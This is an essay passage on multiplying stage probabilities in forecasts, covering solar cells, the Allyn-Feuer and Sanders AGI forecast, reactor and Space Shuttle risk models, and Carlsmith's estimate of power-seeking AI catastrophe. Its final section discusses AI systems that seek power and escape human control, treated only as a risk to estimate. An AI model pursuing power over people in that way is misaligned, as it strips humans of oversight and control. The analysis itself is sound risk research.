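For a solar cell, the hurdles might be a manufacturing cost of $60 per square metre, an efficiency of 20% and a lifetime of 25 years. The advantage of separate hurdles is that a chemist can estimate the lifetime and a production engineer can estimate the cost. But what buyers want is cheap electricity, and these three quantities can compensate for one another. Ignoring interest and installation, the cost of a cell's electricity is proportional to

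manufacturing cost / (efficiency × lifetime)

A cell that just clears all three hurdles scores 60 / (0.20 × 25), or 12. A cell that costs $80 per square metre, converts 25% of the sunlight and lasts 30 years scores 80 / (0.25 × 30), or 10.7. The second cell's cost is a third above the hurdle, but its electricity is 11% cheaper.

If experts give each hurdle a 0.50 chance and the three are independent, the chance of clearing all of them is 0.125. The chance of reaching the electricity price that the hurdles imply is much higher, because a good result on one quantity can offset a bad result on another. It is exactly 0.50 if each quantity is as likely to beat its hurdle by a given factor as to miss it by the same factor.

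This is an especially easy way to leave out routes to an outcome, since the extra routes are different combinations of the same components. The analyst can ask for a range for each quantity, rather than the chance of clearing each hurdle, and use a simulation to combine the ranges. Fixed hurdles still make sense for requirements that nothing else can make up for. If regulators ban a toxic material, no gain in efficiency will get a cell containing it onto the market.

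### Transformative AGI by 2043

The same problem is central to a dispute about a much larger forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on the future of AI. It uses the contest's strict definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. An AI that outperforms every scientist but costs $1,000 an hour wouldn't count, and neither would a cheap one that can't do physical jobs.

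They then listed ten stages and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Stage | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build enough of them | 60% | 2.3% |
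| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause too long a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

Sanders explained some of the forecast's reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 60% for algorithms reflects the short time available and AI scientists' long record of overconfidence about progress, though Sanders considered higher figures completely reasonable. The 40% for fast learning reflects the difficulty of practising in the real world. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate the board and score every game. Self-driving systems need real roads and human supervisors, and they have learned more slowly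 than teenagers. Sanders also found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children.

Sanders pointed out that companies rarely employ people to operate robots remotely, although plenty of capable workers around the world would do it for $1 an hour. If human intelligence can't make today's robots useful enough to justify that wage, human-level AI couldn't either.

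Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the usual complaints about conditioning and unnecessary stages. Their estimates are explicitly conditional, and Sanders said the unconditional figures for some stages would be far lower, because progress toward AGI would speed up the later work. Their strict definition of transformative AGI requires low cost and the ability to do physical work, which makes it harder to skip a stage. The last five stages can still be met if the world isn't peaceful. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, and Sanders thought most wars would not.

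These answers are better than those given for many stepwise models, but the definition doesn't make all ten stages necessary. It doesn't specify how many chips the world must produce or how good a robot's body must be.

### When a strong factor makes up for a weak one

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this the main point of a long critical comment. A surplus in one area can make up for a shortfall in another, so requiring every area to meet its own threshold leaves out many ways to succeed. Christiano compared the forecast to giving 1/32 as the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean, on the mistaken assumption that each quantity must exceed its own mean.

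The chance that five independent quantities all exceed their means is 1/32. But their sum exceeds its mean half the time, and all five quantities are above average in only one in 16 of those cases. When Sanders replied that the forecast multiplied conditional probabilities, Christiano answered that the same objection still applied. In the example, each conditional probability is exactly 1/2, so the estimates and the multiplication are both right, but the result is not the probability that the sum exceeds its mean.

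Christiano's clearest example is robots, because how good they need to be depends on how powerful the AI is. A sufficiently powerful AI could do the work with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's. For an AI between these extremes, humanoid robots could be good enough even if they cost millions of dollars each. The number of chips required likewise depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Christiano declined Sanders's request for rival estimates of the ten stages because most of the stages had no clear meaning until someone specified how the others had turned out.

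The objection applies less to running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that costs had to fall by about five orders of magnitude, and they counted improvements in both software and hardware towards that fall. Christiano first accused them of ignoring the possibility of algorithms much better than the brain, but later called that criticism unfair. Christiano was still unsure what the separate 60% for algorithms then represented. If it is unclear whether a stage means "possible with any amount of computing" or "possible with an affordable amount", readers can't tell whether a later stage about cost counts the same difficulty twice.

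A similar ambiguity affects the last five stages, which together reduce the total by 62%. A commenter argued that this was far too much. On the forecast's own numbers, the first five stages have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, it will probably be just before the deadline, with little time left for a war or a pandemic to interfere. Sanders replied that a late arrival makes the forecast more fragile, because a project with no time to spare would miss the deadline if anything delayed it.

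Who is right depends on whether the forecaster already allowed for the usual wars and recessions in the first five estimates. If not, the forecaster should multiply by the chance that disruptions don't cause a fatal delay. If so, multiplying by that chance counts the same setbacks twice. Christiano read the 70% for war as a correction to an estimate that had ignored war, and suggested that a list of such corrections should also include things that could speed AI up.

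The most important of these is AI that helps with AI research. Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on it. Imagine a 25% chance of a world in which automated research gives each of the first five stages a probability of 0.90, and a 75% chance of a world in which the forecast's own estimates are right. The chance of passing the five stages is then

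0.25 × 0.90⁵ + 0.75 × 0.0106 = 0.16

Multiplying by the forecast's 38% chance of avoiding a fatal delay gives 5.9%, about 15 times the published total. Nearly all of that 5.9% comes from the world with automated research, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely that world is.

### How sensitive the 0.4% is

None of the ten estimates looks extreme, and seven are 60% or higher. Moving each one halfway to certainty (for example, from 60% to 80% or from 16% to 58%) raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 12%. Someone who found all the original estimates slightly pessimistic could therefore get an answer 30 times higher.

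The geometric mean of the forecast's stage probabilities is 58%. If it were 70%, the overall probability would be 3%. A mean of 79% would give 10%, and a mean of 93% would give 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% overall would require unreasonably high estimates for the stages. That is a fair challenge to someone who accepts the ten stages as separate obstacles, but it has less force against Christiano, who doubted that they were separate.

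The estimate depends as much on the deadline as on the list of steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, about 100 times their 0.4% for 2043, and Sanders's quick guess for 2053 was 3%. Sanders also considered AGI by 2043 far more likely than transformative AGI by then, because early versions would probably be expensive and good at only some tasks. People who quote the 0.4% as the chance of human-level AI are therefore misreading it.

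### The forecast in late 2026

The deadline is still 17 years away, but the 60% for algorithms already looks too low. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These successes are weaker evidence about fast learning, because a computer can easily check a proof or run a program. Sanders expected AI to learn that kind of task quickly, unlike teaching children to swim.

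The estimate of running costs has probably aged worst. Christiano read the forecast as equating the brain with 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations per second. A leading AI chip in 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵, so at the top of that range, matching one human would take a million chips. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that costs $2.5 million an hour, 100,000 times too much. Companies need far fewer chips to run one copy of an AI that does a programmer's work. Matching the brain on some valuable tasks is evidently much cheaper than that calculation implies, though the strict definition requires nearly all tasks, and the remaining ones may be more expensive.

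Progress in software is much weaker evidence about robots, since writing a proof or a program requires no physical work. There is more evidence on chips and power. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are on course for $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% in a year, according to a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware. The fifth stage needs this sort of expansion to continue until there are enough chips to do most of the world's work, and a few years of fast growth don't show that it will.

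Government intervention has so far caused only short delays. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026), but Anthropic restored them within three weeks. This record is only mildly reassuring, because stricter rules could follow if AI becomes more powerful.

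The evidence has moved toward Christiano's view on the question that he and Sanders thought most important. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. If that continues, it could improve algorithms, lower costs and speed up robotics at the same time, as in the world with automated research.

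But updating the forecast stage by stage has a limited effect, because even if the first three stages were certain, the remaining seven estimates would multiply to 10%. To get a higher total, a forecaster would have to change the estimates for robots, chips or delays, or agree with Christiano that very capable AI would make those conditions easier to meet.

Some forecasts have underestimated progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. These were short-range forecasts, many of them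 about software, so they don't show that people are equally wrong about factories and robots.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates fall after 2043, even though the milestone excludes physical work, so most of the panel would presumably give transformative AGI by 2043 a chance below 50%. But a forecaster whose median is 2047 could easily give a 30% or 40% chance by 2043, so these dates don't support a figure as low as 0.4%. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress in mathematics.

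The outcome could count much more strongly against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 than in its favor. If transformative AGI arrives by then, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance will have assigned 75 times as much probability to what happened as they did. If it doesn't, they will have assigned only 1.4 times as much as that forecaster, 99.6% compared with 70%.

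## Estimating the risk of reactor and spacecraft accidents

Engineers have used stepwise models since the 1970s to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Some of those accidents have since happened, so the estimates can be checked, unlike a forecast for 2043. Several estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk can also be compared with its complete record of 135 flights.

### From a broken pipe to a melted core

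Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive atoms continue to decay. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must replace the water or the fuel will melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) combined event trees and fault trees to estimate how often the fuel would melt.

After a pipe breaks, the event tree branches at each safety system, and a separate fault tree gives the probability that the system fails. The fault trees use records of failed pumps and valves and of mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, so engineers can estimate how often an emergency cooling system will fail even if none ever has.

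In an invented example, a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The emergency cooling system has two pumps but needs only one, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time, so this sequence melts the core once in 10 million reactor-years. If the building around the reactor then fails early in one in ten of these meltdowns, a large release of radioactivity follows once in 100 million reactor-years. Engineers repeat the calculation for the other sequences they have identified and add the results.

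### When one cause disables every backup

The weak point in this example is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. They may share a power supply or a design fault, or one technician may leave the same valve closed on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple correction uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a pump's failures that come from a cause that disables both pumps. If each pump fails with probability p:

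P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures at the same time. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the terms are 0.1% and 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%. This is eleven times the 0.01% calculated by assuming independence, and it raises the estimated frequency of a melted core from once in 10 million reactor-years to once in about 900,000.

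Adding a third identical pump barely helps if the shared causes disable all three. The chance of losing all the pumps falls only from 0.11% to 0.10%. If failures were independent, it would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%. A pump of a different design with its own power supply would help far more, because it would lower β.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed that a shared cause can disable several supposedly independent safety systems. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, attribute the failures partly to the plant breaking the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor. The last four failed together because they relied on the same supply of compressed air, which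 ran out. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

A team of 60 people led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, spent three years on the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (from once in 100,000 to once in 4,000).

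The team then added stages for the release of radioactivity, the weather and the number of people nearby. The worst accident they reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterward, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. A 1957 government study had polled experts and put the probability of an accident with 3,400 deaths at around one in a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The stepwise figure was about a thousand times lower than this direct estimate. The two studies didn't model exactly the same accident, and the operating record of reactors is far too short to show which figure was closer.

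The executive summary said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Its members thought a factor of five was too small but did not propose another figure.

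Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core, would all fail. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If 1% of failures affected all three rods, it would be about one in a million. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and an ordinary average of the two figures would have been about 500 times higher than the geometric mean.

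Other choices in the study made reactors look too dangerous. The team often used pessimistic assumptions borrowed from safety regulation, and made little allowance for operators' ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues could not weigh the errors in one direction against those in the other, so they could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the power companies' research institute, argued more confidently that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

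The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979 and told its staff to use such models cautiously. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's short history of the episode, quotes a later senior official who recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactivity.

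Rasmussen's team had identified this general kind of accident, attributing an important share of the risk to small leaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. Rasmussen's team had also predicted that the most likely core melt would cause no deaths outside the plant.

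But the model's emergency cooling stage left out the possibility that the cooling would fail because of inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the accident mainly to this inadequate equipment.

The accident was also evidence that 1 in 20,000 was too low. Large American power reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years by 1978. The chance of a core melt in that time was 1.5% at the study's central estimate and 7% at the top of its range. But a single accident cannot show how much higher the true rate was.

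### Counting accidents and reactor-years

The worldwide record is longer, but analysts get different rates from it depending on what they count. The table starts from Benjamin and colleagues' figures. The second and last rows use the same approach but count different things.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-melt accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
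| Reactors whose cores melted (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl in 1986 | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents from risks that analysts already knew about | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | About 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima were hit by the same tsunami, so they are not three independent tests of a model, although the number of melted reactors matters to an insurer. The count that ends with Chernobyl somewhat overstates the accident rate, because it stops just after an accident and leaves out the quieter years that followed. Benjamin and colleagues use this count to argue that the risk was higher in the early years, which is plausible because operators and regulators learned from both accidents.

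Counting only accidents from known risks gives a rate close to the study's 1 in 20,000. This suggests that the probabilities for the listed sequences were reasonable, but not that the total was, because the count excludes the two accidents that the model did not cover. Chernobyl is also a doubtful test because its reactor was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team had not studied. Some analysts get a higher rate by including older accidents in which only a little fuel melted, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966.

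Even with an agreed count, three accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000 per reactor-year. This range barely includes the study's estimate. If the estimate were correct, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be only 4%.

Modern models usually estimate the risk of core damage, a slightly broader category than core melt. For reactors now in operation, most estimates fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year. Westinghouse calculated about 1 in 2 million per year for its AP1000 design. If past reactors had averaged 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of three or more accidents by 2014 would have been about 1 in 2,000, so the lower modern figures cannot be the average rate for that whole period.

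The estimates could still be right for today's reactors, because owners have added equipment and training after each accident. Some of the gap between the estimates and the accident record also comes from what the models cover. Many published figures include only faults that start inside the plant and leave out earthquakes and floods, so they are not comparable with a record that includes Fukushima. Operating experience cannot confirm the lowest figures, because the world's 400 or so reactors would need about 5,000 years to accumulate 2 million reactor-years. As with any very low estimate, most of the risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong.

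### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch in January 1986 because hot gas leaked through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

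The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' view. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets (121 of nearly 2,900) had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed flight's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that this could mean either that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

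The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

Several analysts also produced more formal estimates, which Benjamin and colleagues compare.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
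|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Two limited risk models | 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 |
| Full risk models | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| NASA's estimate for the first flight, made in hindsight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual losses | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

NASA analysts calculated the hindsight figure by applying a model built after the Columbia accident to the Shuttle as it was at each stage of the programme. The model already included the causes of both losses, so its agreement with the record is not an independent test. The result still suggests that the success of the first 24 flights was weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, there was a 12% chance that all 24 would succeed.

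Benjamin and colleagues also removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed model built just before the Challenger flight would have given about a fifth of the true risk. By the 87th flight, such a model would have given about a third.

The shuttle's risk both fell and rose over time. NASA's redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, but a later change in how workers applied foam to the fuel tank raised it by about 80%, because more debris struck the spacecraft. A piece of foam from the tank later damaged Columbia's wing, which led to the spacecraft's destruction. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) similarly finds that the risk changed in steps, and that NASA sometimes raised it by giving up safety margin for better performance. A risk estimate can therefore go out of date when engineers change something that seems minor.

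### Ranking weaknesses

Defenders of these models often say that they are better at ranking weaknesses than at estimating the total risk. Lewis and colleagues largely agreed. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with a type of valve was the biggest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors they studied, and by 1978 the industry had addressed it in the affected reactors. Addressing the problem was worthwhile whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

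A ranking can also be correct when errors in the estimates make the total badly wrong. In *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, Lambert (1975) developed a computer program that ranks a system's weaknesses using relative failure rates. An engineer may know that one valve fails twice as often as another without knowing how often either fails. If every estimate on a list of single failures is three times too low, the order stays the same.

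This protection weakens when the list includes combinations of failures. Suppose one accident needs a single failure with a probability of 0.02%, and another needs two independent failures, each with a probability of 1%, for a joint probability of 0.01%. If every failure is really three times as likely, the first accident has a probability of 0.06% and the second 0.09%, so the order reverses. Common-cause failures can change the order even more, since the two bounds for the control rods differed by a factor of a million.

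Engineers' software can distort both results. A large model contains so many combinations of failures that most programs drop the least likely ones. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy describe a program that keeps a thousand combinations with a probability of one in a billion each but drops a million at one in 100 billion each, and so underestimates the risk about tenfold. They also calculated all 181 accident sequences in one nuclear model exactly and found that the standard shortcuts gave wrong frequencies in a significant share of cases. The shortcuts affected the ranking of components less, which supports the defence, though this was only one model.

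The more serious problem is that a model can rank only the weaknesses it includes. Fire did not stand out as an important cause in the *Reactor Safety Study*, despite the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. Like the people who overlooked missing branches in laboratory fault trees, engineers who rely on a ranking may spend money on the listed problems and neglect a larger one. They also can't use a ranking alone to decide whether to build a reactor or launch a crew, because those decisions depend on the total probability of an accident.

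Building the model may be useful even if neither result is accurate. After the Lewis group recommended wider use of fault trees, the NRC published a handbook by Vesely and colleagues, who emphasized the disciplined collection of information more than the finished model. An engineer who has to trace every cable to a safety system may notice that two cables run through the same tray.

### Learning from near misses

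Near misses can reveal weaknesses that a model has left out, and they are much more common than accidents. To turn them into an estimate, an analyst judges how likely each one was to become an accident, adds up these probabilities and divides by the years of operation:

accident rate ≈ (sum of P(accident given each near miss)) / (reactor-years observed)

Rasmussen's team put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would melt the core at about 1 in 300. One such fire in 300 reactor-years adds 1 in 90,000 to a reactor's yearly risk of a core melt, which is more than a fifth of the total in the team's study. The NRC began analysing near misses systematically after the Lewis report recommended it.

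The hard part is estimating how close each event came to disaster. Rasmussen's team assumed that the last four valves at Browns Ferry could have failed at any moment, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed earlier, when the reactor needed more cooling water. But the valves failed because they ran out of air, and how long the air lasted depended on how often the operators used the valves. By the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low, because they found few truly random elements in what had happened.

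A near miss is easier to use in a risk estimate when it reveals that a safety system was not working. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany found that the emergency shutdown system was inoperable. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If operators test the system monthly, a hidden fault lasts about two weeks on average, so the system is inoperable about 1/659 × 2/52 of the time, or 1 in 17,000. That was four to five times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate.

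NASA had near misses too, but officials took them as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on several flights before Challenger. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion meant nobody understood the seals well enough to predict how deep it would go next time.

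Feynman used past trouble with the main engines to estimate the risk from problems nobody had found yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so his guess implied a 1 in 500 chance per engine per flight, before counting any known faults. NASA's managers had put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000.

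Benjamin and colleagues propose a similar allowance for a whole system, based on how far the total risk in early flights exceeded the known risk. For the first Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the total risk was about ten times the known risk, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. The Delta rocket needed almost no allowance, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Across these programmes and the Shuttle, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem that appeared. A calculated risk therefore needs the largest upward correction when a design is new, which is also when there is the least experience for estimating that correction.

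## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

Stepwise estimates of the risk that an AI escapes human control and takes power rest almost entirely on judgment, because nobody has records of such events. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can look up how often pumps fail and study several past accidents. More than 30 people have given their own figures for the stages of the best-known AI estimate, so we can see where they disagree and how much the method itself affects their totals.

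### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans to reach their objectives and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system whose objectives differ from what its designers intended may try to gain power.

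Carlsmith divides the argument into six stages, which he calls premises, and estimates each one supposing that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
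| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

He conditions his fourth estimate on the earlier premises. If the second and third are true, companies are probably building dangerous systems that people are tempted to use, which makes a disaster much more likely than it looks today. He goes no higher than 65% because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

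Carlsmith discussed Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy in the report. He accepted that his total is a lower bound, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He was also unsure of the numbers. With low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

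In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The updated report keeps the old premise figures, so it doesn't show which of them had changed. A change to one would be enough, since raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% doubles the total.

### Whether six premises force a low answer

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that 5% was far too low and that splitting the scenario into stages was partly why. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review published with Carlsmith's replies, he points out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will put each stage near 50%. Six such stages give about 1.6%, and three give about 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-stage format.

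Another reader simulated the six-stage format without using any information about AI. The simulation drew all six probabilities at random between 0.1 and 0.9, and their product averaged between 1% and 2%. An estimate in that range could therefore come from someone who knows nothing about the subject or from someone with good reasons for every figure.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, and Soares gave his own figures for that version.

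| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Both men used three stages here, so the number of stages can't explain a seventeenfold gap. Soares himself took it as a sign of real disagreement about AI. (Some of the gap may come from definitions, because he had a broader class of dangerous systems in mind than Carlsmith did.)

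Soares then tried the six-premise version and got 69%. He had predicted a result below 77%, and he blamed the fallacy for the drop. Carlsmith's total barely changed, from 5.1% with six premises to 4.6% with three. That suggests caution had not lowered his total, but the merging test works only with fresh estimates, and Carlsmith admitted he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims really do require many things to be true, such as the prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who judges that prediction as a whole, or in two broad stages, may miss how many unlikely things must happen. His report makes the same point about arguments for AI risk: stating them in very few premises can hide conditions that the conclusion needs. He thought three premises was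 close to the minimum, because reasonable people can be separately unsure whether advanced AI will arrive, whether making it safe is hard, and whether humanity will fail.

Soares and Carlsmith came closer to agreeing about dependence between stages. Like Yudkowsky, Soares argued that whatever causes surprises in the early stages probably also affects the later ones. Carlsmith agreed and considered possible shared causes, such as very rapid progress in AI or general incompetence in society's response. He doubted that the difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with how soon AI arrives. The strongest link he could find was that the same people predict both early arrival and difficulty with safety, so if they are right about one, that is a reason to trust them about the other.

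Carlsmith did not think that catastrophes outside his six premises made up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his total, to about 10%.

### Starting from survival

Carlsmith's appendix also restates the question as a list of ways humanity might be fine. For example, perhaps nobody can build APS systems by 2070, or the incentives to build them are weak. The chance that at least one item on the list holds is 95%. Each probability on the list is 100% minus an earlier one, so the list is not an independent check on the 5%. Carlsmith meant it only to counter the feeling that a sceptic should give a low probability to whatever claim is in front of them.

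Soares wanted a model in which survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. In his example, which used numbers that were not his own, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research community takes it seriously and competently (60%). The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Someone who found both this model and Carlsmith's plausible would have to explain why one gives a risk of 77.5% and the other 5%.

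Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that the three conditions aren't all necessary. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. People make the same objection to his own model, and it matters at least as much here. If humanity has even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%.

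The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask whether a particular AI system will take over, when safety requires a lasting situation in which nobody releases a system that would. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing one. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40%, but a forecaster who imagines a single developer will estimate 5%. Lifland suggested that forecasters think like strategy board game players, who identify positions from which they are likely to win, and ask how humanity might reach such a position. His own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

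Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future is too broad a question, because it depends on wars, people misusing obedient AI and many other things the report doesn't cover. A narrower version of Lifland's point still holds, and Carlsmith largely accepted it. A forecaster can ask what would stop every developer from releasing a dangerous system, and for how long, without judging whether the future is good in other ways.

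### What the reviewers' figures have in common

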